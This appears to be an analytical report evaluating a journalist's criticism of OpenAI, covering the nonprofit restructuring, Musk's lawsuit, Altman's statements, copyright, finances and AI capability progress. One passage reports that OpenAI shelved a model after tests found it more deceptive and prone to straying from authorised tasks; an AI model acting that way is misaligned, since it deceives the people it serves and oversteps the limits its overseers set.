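Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain statement, thinks the attorneys general won real safeguards, but he is more worried about whether anyone will use them. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of the corporation they were supposed to supervise. OpenAI agreed to move one more director off the corporation's board within a year. In November 2025, the safety committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview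 with Whitmer.

The other shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share counts equally, they would need about 90% of the shares the Foundation does not own, so the threat to its control is limited unless its stake shrinks.

Whitmer most regrets that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI and run until 2032. The rights used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. He considers the deal much better than the December plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

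Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher about the money, arguing in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity lost more than $250 billion. He says that OpenAI may have needed to offer new investors uncapped shares, but that doing so did not require lifting the caps for existing investors.

Whether the charity lost out depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Mowshowitz cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps limited investors to about $272 billion, with the rest going to the charity. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion in profits over its lifetime, the charity's 26% stake gives it $260 billion, compared with about $728 billion under the old rules. If OpenAI pays out only $300 billion, the charity gets $78 billion instead of $28 billion. The charity gets the same amount under both arrangements if the total is about $370 billion, leaving aside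 the warrant and the nonprofit's small earlier stake.

But the old caps were also rising. Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion from its 2023 investment, and that limit was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, doubling about every four years. The charity's claim would therefore be worth less the longer OpenAI took to make large profits. Still, OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, so investors apparently expect it to earn far more than the break-even amount. If OpenAI builds AGI and becomes enormously profitable, which is the case it was founded to prepare for, the charity probably gave up a great deal of money.

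Mowshowitz is "reasonably happy" with the control rights if OpenAI respects them. He and Whitmer therefore agree that the attorneys general saved important rights, and that the Foundation could still fail to use them.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk went to court with a claim close to Krietzberg's, that OpenAI's leaders had promised to run a charity and then turned it into a business. He first sued in early 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in August. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching that trust and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he wanted the damages to go to charity and the court to undo the for-profit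 structure.

OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control the company. The Ringer reports that Altman told the jury "we created one of the largest charities in the world". Brockman revealed that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial because she considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. When the attorneys general accepted the final deal that October, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called it "hastily arranged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). By then, Delaware had spent more than a year on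 its review.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, so the case depended largely on what he knew before August 2021. This was probably a problem for him because, according to the pre-trial record, Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

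The jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, so the verdict does not settle whether Krietzberg was right about that. In his April 2025 article, he was wary of the company's side of the case. He accepted that OpenAI's countersuit was a genuine response to Musk's attacks, but noted that it came at a "conspicuous time" and presented the company as altruistic.

### Can AI companies restrain themselves?

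Krietzberg argued that regulation is needed because OpenAI and the big technology companies have repeatedly shown that "we cannot trust them" to put people ahead of profit on their own. Two events in late 2026 tested that claim.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it did what people intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

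OpenAI held back a product it could have sold, which counts against the strongest version of Krietzberg's claim. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that this model scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. The company seems to have avoided a decline in alignment, which is worthwhile, but it did not wait for a large improvement.

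On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human ability in nearly every field, than surrender human control. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

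The proposal will not restrain anyone until other companies accept it. It also supports part of Krietzberg's argument about incentives, since companies would need a shared limit less if each could be trusted to hold back on its own. The restructuring is better evidence for his view that outsiders must provide some of the restraint, because OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and kept it only after two attorneys general stepped in.

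## How does he read Altman's public statements, and how have those readings held up?

Krietzberg distrusts much of what Altman says in public about AI, as he does OpenAI's promises. He usually takes a short claim of Altman's and compares it with something checkable, such as an earlier wording, a financial figure or an academic's opinion. He has used this method to question Altman's candour, OpenAI's finances and the technology itself, often within a few lines. Each doubt needs different evidence, and the one about the technology has held up worst.

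### What Altman means by AGI

The Deep View's *What even is AGI, anyway?*, from 29 May 2024, is the best example of this method. Altman had told the Financial Times in 2023 that he spent half his time researching "how to build a superintelligence". A year later, an OpenAI spokesperson told the same newspaper that the company's mission was not superintelligence but beneficial AGI, meaning a system that could do the cognitive tasks a human can do today. The spokesperson said OpenAI studied superintelligence to get there. Krietzberg pointed out that Altman and OpenAI had previously seemed to use the two words interchangeably. The spokesperson's explanation is also odd, because a system far beyond human ability would normally come after one that matches it.

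The correction did not last. McKay reported in *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI* that Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning towards superintelligence. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes him calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else that June. Krietzberg had spotted a real inconsistency, though it does not prove dishonesty, since a company can change its goals.

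OpenAI's traditional understanding of AGI is hard to determine. The spokesperson described human-level cognition. The technology site VentureBeat (2025) gave OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", while McKay, covering the same Altman post, used the charter's economic test. A machine could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might do most paid work well without being smarter than the people it replaced.

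Krietzberg's wider point was that scientists don't share a definition of AGI either. Two months earlier, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had written in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that researchers hotly disputed whether the term "means anything coherent at all". IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), updated in July 2026, still reports no consensus.

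He went further and wrote that there was no evidence superintelligence would ever be possible, and that many researchers had told him the same about AGI. His reasoning was partly that scientists do not understand how the brain gives rise to intelligence or consciousness. This argument is weaker, because it is hard to say there is no evidence for something while also saying nobody has defined it. Engineers can also match what a brain does without understanding how it does it. Chess programs, for example, beat the world champion long before anyone could explain how champions think.

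### Forecasts and motives

At the end of the AGI piece, Krietzberg wrote that companies that talk about AGI and superintelligence have "a very clear business incentive to do so", and that the hype had already attracted plenty of investors.

Altman's best-known forecast fits that description. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Altman also said it might take longer. TechSpot noted that OpenAI was then trying to raise more than $6 billion. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 4,000, the forecast covers roughly early 2030 to late 2035, so it is too early to judge.

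Altman's January 2025 post was easier to check. He said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Companies did start using agents, especially for programming. The wider effect is less clear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

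Later the same month, as rumours circulated that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman told fans to lower their expectations, Fortune (2025) reported. Someone interested only in hype would have let the rumours spread. By June he was making large claims again, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that the least likely part of the work was over.

Musk's lawsuit produced more direct evidence of commercial motives. In October 2022 Altman emailed the board to propose releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before a competitor did, and thought the release would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the email as posted by the programmer Simon Willison. In April 2025 Krietzberg had interpreted Altman's promise of a freely downloadable model as a response to competition from the Chinese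 company DeepSeek. The email makes that reading more plausible. OpenAI released the promised models that August.

An incentive to make a claim is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false. The same applies to the evidence that Altman misled his directors, which Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) condensed into the phrase "chronic liar". Those accusations mostly concern things Altman could have known, such as whether a safety panel had approved a feature. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so neither sincerity nor self-interest on his part would show whether his predictions about it are right.

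### The copyright argument

At the TED conference in April 2025, the host, Chris Anderson, showed a Charlie Brown cartoon that ChatGPT had generated and said it looked like "IP theft". The audience applauded. Altman told them they could clap about that all they wanted, then said people have always taken inspiration from one another. Krietzberg took him to mean that AI models should be allowed to do the same.

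Krietzberg's reply, *Sam Altman’s copyright defense is that GenAI is basically human*, draws on his 2023 interviews with experts in AI, psychology, creativity and art. They told him that human creativity often starts with random brain activity and that artists combine what they borrow with their own experiences and emotions. He wrote that models "struggle mightily with extrapolation beyond that training data" and have no inner experiences to express.

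He also rejected the idea that generative AI democratises art. Pencils, the printing press and Apple's GarageBand music software made it easier for people to create or distribute their work. He argued that generative AI lets people skip the creative process and moves money from millions of artists to a few companies.

The headline is a little unfair to Altman, who made the remark while answering a question at a conference. The article explains that in court, AI companies rely on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Krietzberg's point about money is more useful in a copyright dispute than his point about inner experience, because an artist who has inner experience can still infringe copyright.

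Two federal judges in California disagreed about a similar comparison in June 2025, although both found that the training in their cases was fair use. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup likened authors' complaints about competition from AI to complaints about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person could use a model to produce countless competing works. Chhabria's reasoning is close to Krietzberg's economic argument. The main suits against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

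### OpenAI's money

When someone criticised OpenAI's business model online in the spring of 2025, Altman replied that "as a business we are doing really great". Krietzberg, in *OpenAI raises record $40 billion*, set the reply against the company's figures:

- OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $4 billion.
- It expected to burn $44 billion between 2023 and 2028, then make a $14 billion profit in 2029. The Information, which reported the forecast, said it assumed revenue of more than $100 billion that year, about 25 times the 2024 figure.
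- About 20 million of its 500 million users paid, or 4%.
- The new funding valued it at $300 billion. Verizon and AT&T were each worth about $200 billion and each had revenue above $120 billion.

SoftBank, the Japanese group that had promised $30 billion of the $40 billion, planned to borrow the first instalment. Krietzberg compared the situation to the dot-com boom. He wrote that OpenAI had no "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, and that chatbots were becoming a commodity. He concluded, "What there is, is a very large bubble."

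Investors disagreed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, when the company still made no profit. The valuation kept rising in 2026. People who bought at $300 billion have large paper gains, but those gains cannot settle the question, because prices also rise in a bubble.

Revenue is a better test, and it grew quickly. According to Fortune, Altman said in November 2025 that it was "well more" than the reported $13 billion a year and hinted that it could reach $100 billion by 2027, two years ahead of the forecast Krietzberg had found ambitious. But The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic among business customers and still needed to turn a profit in the next few years. Krietzberg was right about the losses and had a point about competition, but whether OpenAI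 was a bubble depends on whether it eventually makes a profit.

In September 2025 Krietzberg reposted a comment that there was "not enough money" for everything OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had promised. The comment was about a remark by Gil Luria, a D.A. Davidson analyst, who agreed that there was not enough capital for all of it but thought there was enough to continue for "a little while longer". Luria's full answer allows for a long boom before any shortage, which is roughly what has happened so far.

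### GPT-5

In April 2025, Krietzberg included GPT-5 in a list of things that did not exist. OpenAI released it on 7 August, and Altman told reporters it was "very A.G.I.-like".

In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg (2025) called AGI "an entirely hypothetical technology" and asked two computer scientists what they thought of GPT-5. John Licato, of the University of South Florida, said, "This is GPT-4.2." David Bader, of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said improvements were slowing. He was inclined to treat OpenAI's claims of less deception and fewer hallucinations, or invented facts, as marketing until he saw the results. OpenAI did not clarify when Krietzberg asked whether a new design explained the reduction in hallucinations.

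The article is fairer than its title suggests. Krietzberg called GPT-5 "a pretty impressive upgrade" and noted its score of 74.9% on SWE-bench, a software engineering test. He also included Altman's prediction that more computing power and better data would bring "orders of magnitude more gains", which would require spending at "an eye-watering rate".

Shortly before Krietzberg interviewed him, Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "the latest incremental advance" in a post on his own site, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed*. This was consistent with his earlier views, since Krietzberg had already cited him in the AGI piece as doubting that language models would lead to AGI.

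The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) gave a simpler explanation for the disappointment in *17 August 2025*. He thought GPT-5 continued the steady progress of the previous two or three years, but that its number and the way Altman had talked about superintelligence had let people down. A product can fall short of its publicity even if the technology is improving as fast as before. Krietzberg had good evidence that GPT-5 fell short of expectations, but much less for his broader claim that the industry had slowed from "giant leaps to incremental gains".

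### What AI has done since

That broader claim has not held up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025, on mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Krietzberg had noticed that companies were releasing smaller upgrades more often, but frequent small upgrades can add up to fast progress.

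The change in mathematics is even clearer. Krietzberg's April 2025 funding issue also covered a study by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, who gave six leading models the problems from that year's USA Math Olympiad. The best model averaged about 2 points out of 42. All the models claimed to have solved the problems, but the researchers found their reasoning flawed and uncreative. Krietzberg presented this as a "fundamental flaw" of language models. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

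In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In September OpenAI published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The models could not have copied these answers from their training data, so Krietzberg's claim that models struggle to go beyond that data no longer describes the best systems in mathematics, though it may still hold for art. A computer also checked the Navier–Stokes proof, which somewhat weakens the researchers' warning about relying on models without "rigorous human validation".

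His complaint that chatbots are "inherently flawed" has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the questions. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised should care more about the 86% figure.

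These results bear on Krietzberg's statement that there is "no evidence" superintelligence will ever exist. Solving famous math problems is evidence that machines can outdo the best human experts at some very difficult intellectual work, though not that they can surpass people in nearly every field. The results don't clarify what AGI means or why Altman talks about it as he does.

By August 2025, Krietzberg had softened his wording, writing that it was "not clear that we ever will" reach AGI. In the March 2026 interview that Roush excerpted, he said he has to "sit where the science is" and gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the technology. That interview came two months before OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture.
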